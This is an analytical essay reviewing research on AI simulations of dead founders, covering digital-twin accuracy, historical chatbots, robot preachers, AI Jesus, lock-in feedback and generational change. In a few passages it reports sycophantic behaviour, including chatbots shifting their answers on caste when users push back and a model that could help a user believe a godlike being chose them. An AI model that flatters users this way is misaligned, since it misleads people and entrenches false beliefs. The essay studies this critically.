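Researchers can test how faithfully a simulation represents an individual by simulating living people and asking each person and their copy the same questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) did this in 19 studies with 164 measured outcomes. They built each copy by giving a language model one person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and money.

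To calculate accuracy, they divided the average distance between a person's answers and the copy's by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the copy chooses 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated a correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had copies that did too. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of answers rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they had no such relationship.

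| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Age, sex, income and other demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model used | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using the full record instead of demographics alone improved accuracy by only 0.002, which could be chance. It also helped the model tell people apart slightly better. The copies relied on stereotypes and reasoned more consistently than people do.

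*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains why such copies can look accurate. If average support for a tax is 60 out of 100 and Maria's is 80, a model that answers 60 for everyone is wrong about Maria but close for most people, so it scores well without any information about individuals. In all four of the paper's datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model's personalised predictions.

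Ahn and colleagues tested whether people's departures from the average were mostly random, in which case the errors might not matter. They used a survey that had asked the same people the same questions twice, usually about four weeks apart, and estimated that 61% of the variation in those departures was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions, such as liking jazz but disliking cilantro, rather than a general tendency to give high or low answers. The language model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific variation, whereas people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

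More biography may add little because it rarely bears on the particular question, but Ahn and colleagues could not rule out that the models fail to use relevant information they have. A simple statistical method using the same records predicted two to three times as much of people's departures from the average as the language models did, although it had also learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. Further training on people's answers didn't help the language models, and both of the trained models that Ahn and colleagues examined recovered less of the question-specific part than before. The language models did better on questions about support for policies, recovering roughly a quarter of the question-specific part. This is more encouraging for simulated founders, because people would often consult them about policy.

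The closest comparison to a simulation of a dead founder is a simulation built from someone's own writing. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models people's Facebook posts and asked them to complete a personality questionnaire as the author would. Adding more text did not reliably reduce the errors, and the models often placed people with very high or low scores near the middle. Founders tend to be unusual people, so a similar error could remove the traits that make people want to consult them. But the study used older models, and Facebook posts are less revealing than a lifetime of letters and speeches.

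Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that relevant information about a person improved predictions of personality. A simulation would therefore probably be most faithful on subjects the founder discussed directly, and on those subjects people could also read what he said.

### The Dennett experiment

In an earlier experiment that seemed more promising, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, with David Schwitzgebel, further trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, and the model answered each one four times. Readers then tried to pick his answer out of the five. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), 25 experts on his work chose correctly 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected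 from guessing. People with no background in philosophy did little better than guessing.

The experts scored well above chance but were still wrong about half the time, and the model was far weaker than today's. However, the experiment measured whether readers could recognise Dennett's answer, not whether the model's answers matched his opinions. A reply can use a philosopher's vocabulary and favourite examples and still express a view he rejected. Dennett could have checked for this, but he died in 2024.

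### Why the dead are harder

Most founders never completed a questionnaire, and the records they left are a biased sample of what they thought. Public figures write speeches for an audience, and they or their families may destroy private papers. Martha Washington burned nearly all the letters she and George Washington had exchanged. Breen argues that a model asked about Lincoln's private reasoning on emancipation will drift into historical fiction, because it has no access to the inner life behind his published words.

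Views also change over a lifetime. Madison opposed a national bank as unconstitutional in 1791, but as president he signed the law creating one in 1816. A simulation trained on all his papers might give either position, or a compromise he never held. Telling it which year to speak from may not be enough. Zhang and Ma gave models dates and news from different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic, but this made little difference to how well the models predicted people's answers.

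A living person, such as Toridoll's founder, can point out errors in a simulation of them. Matsushita is dead, so nobody can correct Panasonic's AI version of him in that way on subjects where he left no recorded opinion.

### A test with withheld documents

Researchers could still test a simulation against papers that were not used to build it. They would need a founder with a large private archive that is not yet online. Archivists would set aside a few hundred letters in which he made a decision or gave an opinion, and developers would build the simulation from everything else. For each letter, historians would describe the situation as he understood it at the time and have the simulation predict his decision or opinion, with a confidence level.

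The main difficulty is ensuring that the model was not trained on the letters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers' stated cutoff dates are unreliable and that only a model's release date gives a safe limit, so the archivists should keep the letters offline until after the model's release. As a further check, researchers could follow *TimeCapsule* (2026), which gave a model the opening of a withheld document and measured how much of its wording the model reproduced.

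The simulation would also have to be more accurate than a guess based on what people like the founder usually thought. Suppose he agreed with most of his contemporaries in 150 of 200 letters and disagreed in 50. A model that always gave the common view would be right 75% of the time without any information about him. A simulation that got those 150 right and 10 of the others would score 80%, but it would still be wrong about 40 of the 50 letters in which he disagreed.

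To test part of the updated question, developers could also train a simulation only on what Madison wrote before 1800, tell it about the events of the next 16 years, and ask whether he would sign the bank bill. The bill is so famous that a modern model's training data would include the outcome, but less-known changes of mind in unpublished letters would work. Success would show that the simulation could predict how a person learned from events during his own life. It would be weaker evidence about how he would respond to two more centuries of events, because there are no letters to check those predictions against.

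### How errors could weaken or strengthen old values

If a simulation of a founder picks up modern values from its training data, it is less likely to entrench old ones. An institution that reveres a nineteenth-century founder might receive advice that reflects the views of writers from the 2020s more than his. Each time the institution replaced the underlying model, the advice would probably shift with the opinions in the newer training data. The simulation could then take part in moral change, but only because it represented the founder inaccurately.

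That protection would disappear if the institution froze the model. The frozen model would preserve a mixture of the founder's recorded opinions and the assumptions of the year developers built it. Two centuries later, people might defend a view from 2026 because they believed it was the founder's.

Errors can also make a founder seem more conservative than he was. A bounded model is likely to fill gaps in his writings with the common opinions of his period, and a modern one may exaggerate those opinions because they sound historical. Francis Jackson, the Boston abolitionist, supported votes for women when most of his contemporaries did not. A simulation of him might express the prejudices of 1861 on a related subject he never discussed. If a charity treated that answer as binding, it would entrench a view he might have opposed.

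Users would have trouble noticing either kind of error, because a chatbot can sound equally confident whether it is repeating a recorded opinion or inventing one. Builders could reduce the risk by making the simulation cite the founder's words for each claim and decline to answer when there were none to cite. But it would then be least useful for new questions, which are the main reason to consult a simulation.

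### What better models might change

Simulations of the past are improving quickly. OpenAI's best score for writing passages in Chronologic rose from 26 to almost 72 in about two years. Levine and colleagues estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, several times what they used for Talkie. Underwood and colleagues found that reasoning models picked genuine answers over their own poor ones 71% to 84% of the time. They suggest that the first plausible historical chatbots may come from models that are trained on later history and critique their own output, rather than from models whose training data excludes that history.

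Better models would probably remove the caricature and most of the obvious anachronisms, and they might infer more from a founder's papers. But they could not recover opinions that the papers neither state nor imply. The remaining errors would also be harder to spot, so people might trust a simulation more even when it was no more faithful on new subjects.

People alive now could leave much better evidence, for example through the long interviews that Finnveden and colleagues propose. A founder could also say what kind of evidence or argument should change his mind. Later simulations would still be guesswork on subjects he hadn't foreseen, but he would have chosen how they should revise his views. A whole-brain emulation would not depend on such records, although someone would still have to brief it.

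## Whether people would defer to a simulated authority

A simulated founder with no formal power can preserve old values only if people accept its answers, however faithful the simulation is. Researchers have measured several reactions to simulated authorities, and these reactions are easy to confuse. Suppose an employee asks an AI Matsushita about her plan to close a factory. Curiosity is wanting to hear its answer, and comfort is feeling better afterwards. Trust is believing that the answer is sound, or that Matsushita really would have given it. Obedience is following the answer and keeping the factory open, although she still thinks closing it is right.

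A simulation of a founder could entrench the founder's values if followers trust it enough to change their minds, or obey it against their own judgment. Followers who consult it out of curiosity or for comfort do neither, though they might return often enough to come to trust it. Most of the evidence is about people who use simulations for curiosity or comfort, and nobody appears to have tested whether followers obey a simulation of their own founder.

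### A conversation with 1930

Many people think earlier generations were morally better, which gives them a reason to defer to those generations. The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert call this belief the illusion of moral decline, because decades of surveys show little sign that people have become less kind or honest. *Time Machine Experiments* tested whether talking with Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, would weaken the belief.

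The researchers recruited 240 adults in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to Talkie and 119 to a modern model, GPT-5.5. Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. They then learned which kind of model they had, asked it a few questions, and played a guessing game. Each person saw four of twelve unfinished sentences about contested subjects such as contraception, capital punishment and married women's paid work, and guessed whether the model would call the practice good, bad or neither, and why. They had up to three attempts at each sentence, with a score after each attempt. The two models gave opposite answers on ten of the twelve sentences. Talkie's objection to interracial marriage, for instance, was that "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". After another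 free conversation, participants repeated the ratings. Half of them finished the study within 22 minutes.

To measure perceived decline, the researchers subtracted each person's rating of the past from their rating of the present. Someone who gave people today a 4 and people 100 years ago a 6 scored −2.

| Average result | Talkie, before | Talkie, after | GPT-5.5, before | GPT-5.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
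| Rating of people 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| Present minus past (negative means decline) | −0.80 | 0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |
| Share who said people value morality less today | 61.2% | 40.5% | 53.8% | 50.4% |

The score rose by 0.79 points more with Talkie than with GPT-5.5, a difference of 0.56 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. Ratings of people today barely moved in either group, so the rise with Talkie came mostly from participants lowering their opinion of the past.

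Talkie's users agreed more strongly that they now viewed the past and present differently (by 0.59 standard deviations). But they were only slightly more likely to say that the conversation had made them rethink their own values (0.12), and that difference could be due to chance. One participant did wonder which of today's beliefs "future generations will find shocking".

The experiment measured participants' opinions of a period minutes after one session, not whether anyone would accept a ruling from the past. It also cannot show that Talkie's training cutoff caused the change, because Talkie is a smaller model that writes in an older style, and its users knew it was historical. Ratings of people 20 years ago also fell more with Talkie, although its training data included nothing from that period. The researchers suggest that participants who lowered their rating of 1930 then adjusted their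 ratings of the years in between.

Talkie's verdicts may also have misrepresented the views of its time. The researchers could compare its verdicts on eight of the sentences with Gallup polls on the same subjects, and the majority agreed with only five. The comparison is rough because the polls date from 1936 or later.

### Why followers might react differently

A faithful simulation of the past can weaken reverence for it, because people can ask about things they would rather not know. Talkie's users asked whether women were men's equals and whether all races were equal. Many challenged it when its general support for equality clashed with its opinion of a particular group. A book of quotations can't answer such questions, so someone who admires Abraham Lincoln for the Gettysburg Address may not know that in an 1858 debate he denied favouring the social and political equality of Black and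 white people. An accurate simulation of Lincoln as he was that year would say so to anyone who asked. An institution that wanted to protect its founder's reputation would therefore have a reason to make the simulation less accurate.

Followers may not react as these participants did, though. No participant's career or religion depended on Talkie's opinions, and they were rating a whole population, not someone they revered. A follower who hears a shocking answer from a simulation of her founder can call him a man of his time, blame the software, or conclude that he was right.

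Some followers will already share the old opinion and respect the founder more for stating it. Participants' political position did not reliably predict how much their ratings changed, which is weak evidence against this. But the analysis combined users of both models, so we can't tell from it whether people who agreed with Talkie reacted differently from the rest.

The researchers propose training a similar model on one person's writings up to a certain date, or on the records of one institution. Repeating the experiment with a simulated founder and his followers would show whether they respect him less after learning his lesser-known opinions.

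### Robot preachers

Experiments in temples study people who are more like real believers. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) began with a survey of 398 visitors to Kodaiji, a temple in Kyoto, who had just heard either a human priest or Mindar, a robot preacher that represents the Buddhist deity of mercy. The researchers paid each visitor 1,000 yen and invited them to give some of it to the temple. Of those who had heard Mindar, 68% gave something, compared with 80% of those who had heard the priest.

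The visitors had chosen whom to hear, and the sermons were different. In Mindar's audience, 39% believed in God, compared with 62% of the priest's. The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for belief and earlier gifts, but only a randomised experiment could rule out other differences.

In an experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore, a robot preached on some randomly chosen days and a human on the others, using the same text from the *Tao Te Ching*. Among the 239 visitors, those who heard the robot rated the preacher more than a point less credible on a five-point scale than those who heard the human. They also rated the temple less credible, gave less money, and were less likely to agree to hand out flyers. They were slightly less willing to pass on the message, though that result barely reached statistical significance.

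In a third study, 274 American Christians recruited online read one sermon, which the researchers attributed to either an AI program or a preacher. On average, readers rated the AI's credibility at 4.40 out of 10 and the preacher's at 7.55. They also expected to feel less committed to their church and their faith if they heard the AI's sermon there.

Jackson and colleagues explain these results with a theory of how people choose whom to learn from. Someone who eats an unfamiliar mushroom gives good evidence that he believes it is safe. Similarly, a priest who fasts or stays celibate shows that he believes what he preaches, but a robot gives up nothing.

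A simulated founder might partly escape this problem, because followers could credit it with any sacrifices the real founder made, such as going to prison or dying for his beliefs. Mindar's divine identity did not make it as credible as an ordinary priest, but it recites a fixed sermon and cannot answer questions. The researchers also collected their data before ChatGPT made people used to fluent conversation with machines. Their experiments are good evidence that believers distrusted robot preachers at the time, but weaker evidence about how people would respond today to a simulated founder who can reply. The experiments also measured trust and generosity, not whether people would follow an instruction.

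### Simulated gods and teachers

Believers can find a religious chatbot useful without accepting that a god is speaking through it. Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, interviewed 15 Bangladeshi Hindus who had some experience of generative AI. A 52-year-old woman who knew little about the scriptures used AI to find verses relevant to stress at work. A 31-year-old man used it as a "loophole" to get around caste rules and learn what was in texts he was forbidden to touch because he was not a Brahmin.

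Several of them objected when a system spoke as the deity. One said that an encounter with a god comes after years of discipline, and that an app offering answers from Krishna bordered on blasphemy. Another had tried a chatbot based on the *Bhagavad Gita*, in which Krishna advises the warrior Arjuna. He found its answers confident but generic, and said that Krishna's advice depends on knowing Arjuna across many lives.

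A third man described AI videos in which Krishna says sentimental things about teenage love that appear nowhere in the *Gita*. He and his friends used to laugh at invented quotations like these. Now that they came with a realistic face and voice, laughing at them felt like laughing at the god, even though he knew the words were false. If simulated founders have the same effect, people might hesitate to criticise one in public even when they don't trust it. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this reaction is.

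The best-documented simulated religious figure is the AI Jesus that a Catholic chapel in Lucerne installed in a confessional for two months in 2024. *Deus in Machina* (Haslbauer, Reichherzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that software retrieved Bible passages related to what a visitor had said, GPT-4o wrote a reply, and a video likeness of Jesus spoke it. Each conversation ended with a prayer or blessing, and nothing from it carried over to the next. In an earlier trial of a voice-only version, 18 people gave generally favourable ratings, and the Christians among them were more positive about its spiritual side. One participant thought Jesus was too important a figure for regular use.

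Visitors held about 900 conversations with the finished version. They raised subjects such as loneliness, war, the afterlife and sexual abuse in the Church, according to ABC News' *Swiss 'AI Jesus' project to bridge digital and the divine*. Most visitors took the AI seriously, and more Catholics than Protestants found it stimulating. The chapel's theologian told the news site stol.it that 60% of the 290 people who filled in a questionnaire said they felt religiously or spiritually stimulated. But most visitors came only once, and some complained that the answers lacked depth.

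These figures show curiosity and some comfort among people who chose to visit, but not whether anyone took the AI's advice. The theologian Anna Puzio feared a subtler influence. She told stol.it that the system drew uncritically on old religious texts, gave an outdated picture of women, and so strengthened ideas that theologians had long abandoned. Nobody measured whether visitors left with more traditional views.

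There is less evidence about Buddhist chatbots. The Japan Times (2025) reported that 100 to 200 monks in Bhutan would try BuddhaBot Plus, which quotes the Buddha's discourses and adds explanations, and that all monks might have it by March 2027 at the earliest. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions in which one Buddhist had asked a general chatbot for help with a scripture because no teacher was available. Another found ChatGPT's answers so good that a separate Buddhist AI seemed hardly worth building. Others worried about treating AI as a spiritual authority. These accounts describe people using chatbots and taking comfort in them, and no results have yet been published on how monks in the Bhutanese trial respond.

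### Testing obedience directly

People's accounts suggest they would resist moral orders from a machine. *Robots in the moral loop* describes a field study in which participants faced military dilemmas with advice from either a robot or a human. Many doubted the robot's moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons.

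People may not notice how far advice has influenced them, so they may be sincerely mistaken when they say they made up their own minds. Das and colleagues cite an experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) in which ChatGPT's advice changed people's moral judgments even though they knew the advice came from a chatbot. The campaign appearances of simulated dead politicians can't settle whether people would defer to such figures, because nobody measured how the appearances affected votes.

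A company or charity that reveres its founder could run a better test. Employees would first record how they wanted to divide a real budget between two projects. The researchers would randomly choose one project to recommend, and would attribute the recommendation to the simulated founder for half the employees and to an ordinary chatbot for the rest. Everyone would then allocate the money. If 30% moved towards the recommendation when it came from the founder, and 20% when it came from the chatbot, the founder's name would account for the 10-point difference. To separate trust from obedience, the researchers would ask employees privately which project they now preferred. Those who had moved the money without changing their minds would have obeyed.

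### Chatbots that defer to their users

A simulation can also defer to its followers. Some of the Hindus whom Das and colleagues interviewed noticed this when they asked AI systems about caste. The systems tended to describe caste as a matter of personal qualities and duties, but could switch to treating it as fixed by birth when someone reworded the request. The Lucerne AI Jesus had instructions both to "follow the people's requests" and to challenge visitors who were seeking growth.

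People may not notice this flexibility. In a study of AI fortune-telling in China, *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It* (2026), one participant thought AI was more genuine "because it isn't influenced by what I want to hear". Yet the study found that users could tailor their readings. Some participants in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) also saw AI as impartial, though others feared that it could steer their prayers or come between them and God. *The Xeno Sutra* (2025) warns that a sycophantic model may help someone believe that a godlike being has chosen them as its messenger.

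A simulated founder that changed its answers when users pushed back would be poor at preserving old values. Believers who wanted opposite things could each get its approval, and might then hold their opinions more firmly. An institution could prevent this by training the simulation to keep its answers under pressure, or by publishing one official answer to each question. Either would give the founder's opinions more influence, but followers might like the simulation less.

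### Feedback between users and models

If a model learns from its users and they trust what it tells them, it can repeat their own opinions back to them as if they came from someone else. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback could make a whole population confident of something false. They use "lock-in" for a belief that becomes dominant and very hard to change, a looser standard than Finnveden and colleagues' definition of value lock-in.

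In their mathematical model, each person keeps receiving imperfect evidence about an unknown quantity and combines it with an AI's estimate, which is based partly on what people believe. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own evidence a second time when it comes back to them through the AI. The AI then learns from their increased confidence and passes it on again.

Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other as seriously as oneself, and 0.1 means discounting the other's confidence by a factor of ten. Each time beliefs pass from the people to the AI and back, the existing confidence is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 people and weights of 0.05 and 0.1, this factor is 0.5, so the feedback dies out and new evidence leads everyone to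 the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4. Confidence in early opinions then grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give a source less weight as the group behind it grows, so having many users does not guarantee lock-in. Fact-checking and knowledge that AI gains independently of people would also work against lock-in. The model applies less well to moral questions, which may have no correct answer that evidence could reveal.

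The researchers also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each playing a person with an opinion taken from a Reddit debate forum. Another copy played an expert who saw everyone's opinions and summarised them. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for the young, the group's opinions converged near one extreme of the scale. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the expert, and no new evidence arrived during the debate. Real people might be less willing to change their opinions.

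Their third source was a year of real conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured how varied the users' messages were on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could study, as the hypothesis predicts. On other measures, results for one update were mixed. When they followed the most active users individually, all six estimates pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why variety fell.

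None of this tested simulated founders, and a frozen simulation would not create the feedback because it would never learn from its users, making λ₁ zero. If its confidence also stayed fixed, its influence in the model would shrink as people gathered their own evidence. Its influence would not shrink among followers who considered the founder infallible, but that would be due to their reverence rather than feedback.

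A company that kept retraining its simulated founder on employees' conversations could create a loop that feeds their own opinions back to them. Suppose there are 100 employees, the simulation gives each one's opinion a weight of 0.05, and employees would give an ordinary chatbot's opinion a weight of 0.1. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.5, which is below 1, so the feedback would fade. If the founder's name raised the employees' weight to 0.3, the product would be 1.5, and the feedback would grow. The company could then become certain of opinions its employees had held when the retraining began, while believing that it had learned them from the founder.

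## How much moral change depends on people dying

Even the most deferential followers of a simulated founder will eventually die, and the people who replace them may think differently, but the simulated founder will remain. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill calls death a "natural brake" on how long any set of values can last, because each generation replaces the one before it without inheriting exactly the same values. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents die, and MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work in a similar way. If so, a founder who remains indefinitely would remove one cause of moral progress.

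Values can change as people die and others gradually replace them, or when death removes one powerful person whose opinion outweighed everyone else's. A simulated founder might interfere with either process, but the evidence about the two comes from very different sources.

### Splitting a change in opinion

Survey researchers call it cohort replacement when a population's views change because older people die and younger people take their place. The rest of any change comes from people changing their minds. Suppose researchers ask a church's 1,000 adult members whether women should be allowed to become priests. Over the next 20 years, 300 members die and 300 young people join.

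| Group | Supporters at the start | Supporters 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 700 members present throughout | 280 (40%) | 315 (45%) |
| 300 members who die | 60 (20%) | – |
| 300 members who join | – | 210 (70%) |
| Whole church | 340 (34%) | 525 (52.5%) |

The church gains 185 supporters. Replacement accounts for 150 of them (210 − 60), or about four-fifths, and changes of mind account for the other 35 (315 − 280). The 35 is a net figure. For example, 100 members might have come to support women priests while 65 others stopped supporting them.

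Most surveys sample different people each time, so researchers usually compare the answers of people born in the same years across surveys. If Americans born in the 1950s answered about the same way in 1990 and 2010 while national opinion changed, then most of the change probably came from younger generations replacing older ones. A panel survey, which follows the same people over time, can also show whether individuals changed their minds and whether the change lasted.

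### How rarely adults change their minds

In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the question was dropped from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) investigated how such changes happen. They examined 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour, using panels from the same survey that ran between 2006 and 2014. The adults in each panel answered questions three times over four years.

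Their method depends on which earlier answer better predicts the third one. If people have settled opinions and merely waver around them, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. If people change their minds for good, the second answer should predict it better, because it is more up to date. Kiley and Vaisey wrote the prediction as

third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

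where β measures how consistently people answer and φ is the share of the weight that goes to the more recent answer. A φ of 0.5 means no sign of lasting change, and a φ near 1 means that changes tend to last. Most of their estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer in the second interview. If all of them had only been wavering, about 129 would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people are the only evidence of lasting change, and they make up less than 1% of the sample.

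Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the 183 measures, about 40%. The share of people who seemed to have changed for good over two years was below 1% for most measures and never above 5%. Where age made a clear difference, people under 30 usually changed more than older people. Kiley and Vaisey concluded that cultural change in general comes more from generational turnover than from persuasion.

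Small changes can add up, though. If a different 1% of people changed their minds every two years, 20% would have done so after 40 years. The method also misses any shift that moves everyone's answers in the same direction by the same amount, because the constant in the equation absorbs it, so a society where everyone slowly became a little more tolerant could look settled.

Later work has mostly confirmed that adults' attitudes are stable, but researchers disagree about how stable. A second analysis of the same panels, with a different statistical method and more than 500 questions, found even stronger signs of settled opinions. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six much longer panels and argues that attitudes can still change after major life transitions, which short panels may miss. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal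 Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers asking whether adults change instead of how much. According to its summary of the field, most attitudes and values show low rates of lasting change in adulthood.

### Same-sex marriage

American opinion on same-sex marriage changed too fast for generational replacement to explain most of the shift. Gallup found that support for legally recognising these marriages rose from 39% of adults in 2006 to 55% in 2014. Over eight years, only about one in eight adults is replaced by someone newly come of age. Even if the newcomers were 50 percentage points more supportive than the people they replaced, replacement would have added about 6 of the 16 points. Most of the rest must have come from people who changed their minds.

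Kiley and Vaisey found the same pattern in individuals. People's answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change. Support for legalising marijuana also rose quickly in those years, but mainly because younger generations replaced older ones. They think gay rights differed because the subject was constantly in the news and leading politicians, including President Obama, publicly changed their positions. Few issues can get that much attention at once, so Kiley and Vaisey expect most opinions to change more slowly.

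People can also turn against a change they once supported. In Gallup's polls, Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025. Some supporters may have left the party, but deaths could not have caused a drop that large in three years.

If leaders who publicly change their minds help other people change theirs, a simulated founder could slow moral change even within its followers' lifetimes. Followers who look to the simulation for guidance would never see it reconsider, unless its owners altered it or it could learn.

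### After the death of an eminent scientist

Researchers can observe what happens to a scientific field when a dominant figure dies. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They took each paper that a scientist had led in the last five years of life and used software to find other papers on the same topic in a medical database, based on titles, abstracts and keywords. They treated each resulting group of papers as a subfield.

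The economists then compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive. If papers fell by 2% in the first group and by 10% in the second, they would attribute a relative gain of roughly 8% to the death. The two groups had been developing in the same way before the deaths, and the comparison removes trends that affected both.

After a star died, former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Co-authors had produced only about 11 of every 100 papers, so the subfield lost about 2 papers per 100 and gained about 8. Azoulay and colleagues estimated an overall increase of 5.2%, which could be due to chance, but the shift from co-authors to other scientists was clear.

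Most of the additional papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and their papers were disproportionately influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%. The newcomers wrote less in other fields, so their total output did not increase.

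The stars had rarely controlled money or journals directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review government grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders simply did not want to challenge such eminent people. The increase was about 13% where the star was more heavily cited and 4% where the star was less cited, which fits that explanation.

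Some stars seemed to keep their influence after death through their colleagues. In subfields where an especially eminent star had died, outsiders' papers increased by about 14% if few of the star's co-authors sat on grant panels, but did not clearly increase if many did. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, since the subfields may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that a simulation of the star might matter less than the living colleagues who could use it. A simulated star that criticised every rival's paper might also keep discouraging outsiders.

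The result is hard to apply to moral change. Azoulay and colleagues counted publications, which doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs changed, and they warn against applying their findings even to sciences that work differently, such as pure mathematics or particle physics. They also leave open whether society gains from the newcomers, since a dominant scientist may help a young field develop. Other tests of Planck's own claim found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than beginners do.

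A whole society rarely depends on one person's approval as a small research field can. A company or church with a revered founder is more like such a field. Even there, the study supports only a moderate effect, because outsiders also kept contributing papers to subfields whose stars were still alive.

### Dictators and their successors

When a dictator dies, the effect can be much larger. Caplan (2008) argues in *The totalitarian threat* that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. In his 2005 summary on Econlib, he noted that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and that Deng let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. In another Econlib post, he wrote that after a successful revolution "prospects are bleak until the whole founding generation dies off".

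The political scientist Joseph Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, disputes the usual account of how Khrushchev and Deng won power, but agrees that both successions produced leaders more inclined to reform. Neither man belonged to a new generation. Khrushchev was about 15 years younger than Stalin, and Deng was already 72 when Mao died. The change was that the ruler who could overrule or dismiss them had died, so the replacement of one generation by another explains little of the shift in policy.

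Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had never aged. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, disagreed in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2018). He had used a database of political leaders to estimate how the risk of losing power changes with a ruler's age, and then removed the effect of ageing. Dictators in his data ruled for about 12 years on average, and without ageing they would have ruled for about four years longer. He said that few dictators die at home in bed and that most lose power to the ambitious people around them.

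The two estimates are far apart. For Stalin to have an 80% chance of lasting the 65 years from 1953 to 2018, his risk of losing power would have to average about 0.3% a year. If dictators rule for 16 years on average and face the same risk every year, that risk is about 6%, and the chance of lasting another 65 years is between 1% and 2%. Stalin had already killed or frightened most of his potential rivals, so his own risk was probably well below average, but 0.3% is still very low.

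An average can also hide the cases that matter most for lock-in. Suppose ending ageing made no difference to 98 out of 100 dictators but let the other two rule for an extra 200 years each. The average would rise by only four years. Sandberg's data include no ruler who escaped ageing, so they cannot show how many such cases there would be. *AGI and Lock-in*, which appeared in 2023 before Sandberg had published his full results, cites both men and calls the size of the effect unclear.

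According to the political scientist Jacob Nyrup, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Better medicine may be keeping dictators alive, or they may have become better at holding on to power. Only the first explanation would suggest that death had been limiting their rule.

### An adviser who never dies

If a simulated founder only gives advice, his followers still die and are replaced. Suppose the church in the earlier example consults a simulation of its founder, who opposes women priests, and his advice reduces support among new members from 70% to 50%. After 20 years, 465 of the 1,000 members would support women priests instead of 525, which is still well above the original 340. To cancel the effect of replacement, the founder would have to make the new members as opposed as the ones who died.

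He would have the best chance of doing that while they were young. If people settle most of their opinions by early adulthood, as Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest, a simulated founder who teaches in the church's schools could do more to entrench his views than one who advises its bishops. He could also slow change by helping to choose new members. If the church admitted only people he approved of, new members would still replace old ones, but the range of opinions might not change.

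The evidence therefore supports the worry that simulated founders could delay moral change. It gives little reason to think that their advice alone could lock in a community's values permanently, because they would have to persuade each new generation, and even adults with settled views sometimes change their minds quickly.

This protection would weaken if the followers stopped dying too. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that medical progress after AGI could end human ageing. If the church's 300 oldest members had lived on with their views unchanged, and 300 young people had still joined, 585 of 1,300 members (45%) would support women priests after 20 years, instead of 52.5%. Newcomers would still shift opinion, but more slowly. The oldest members might keep the senior posts, and then the church's policy could change much less than its members' opinions.

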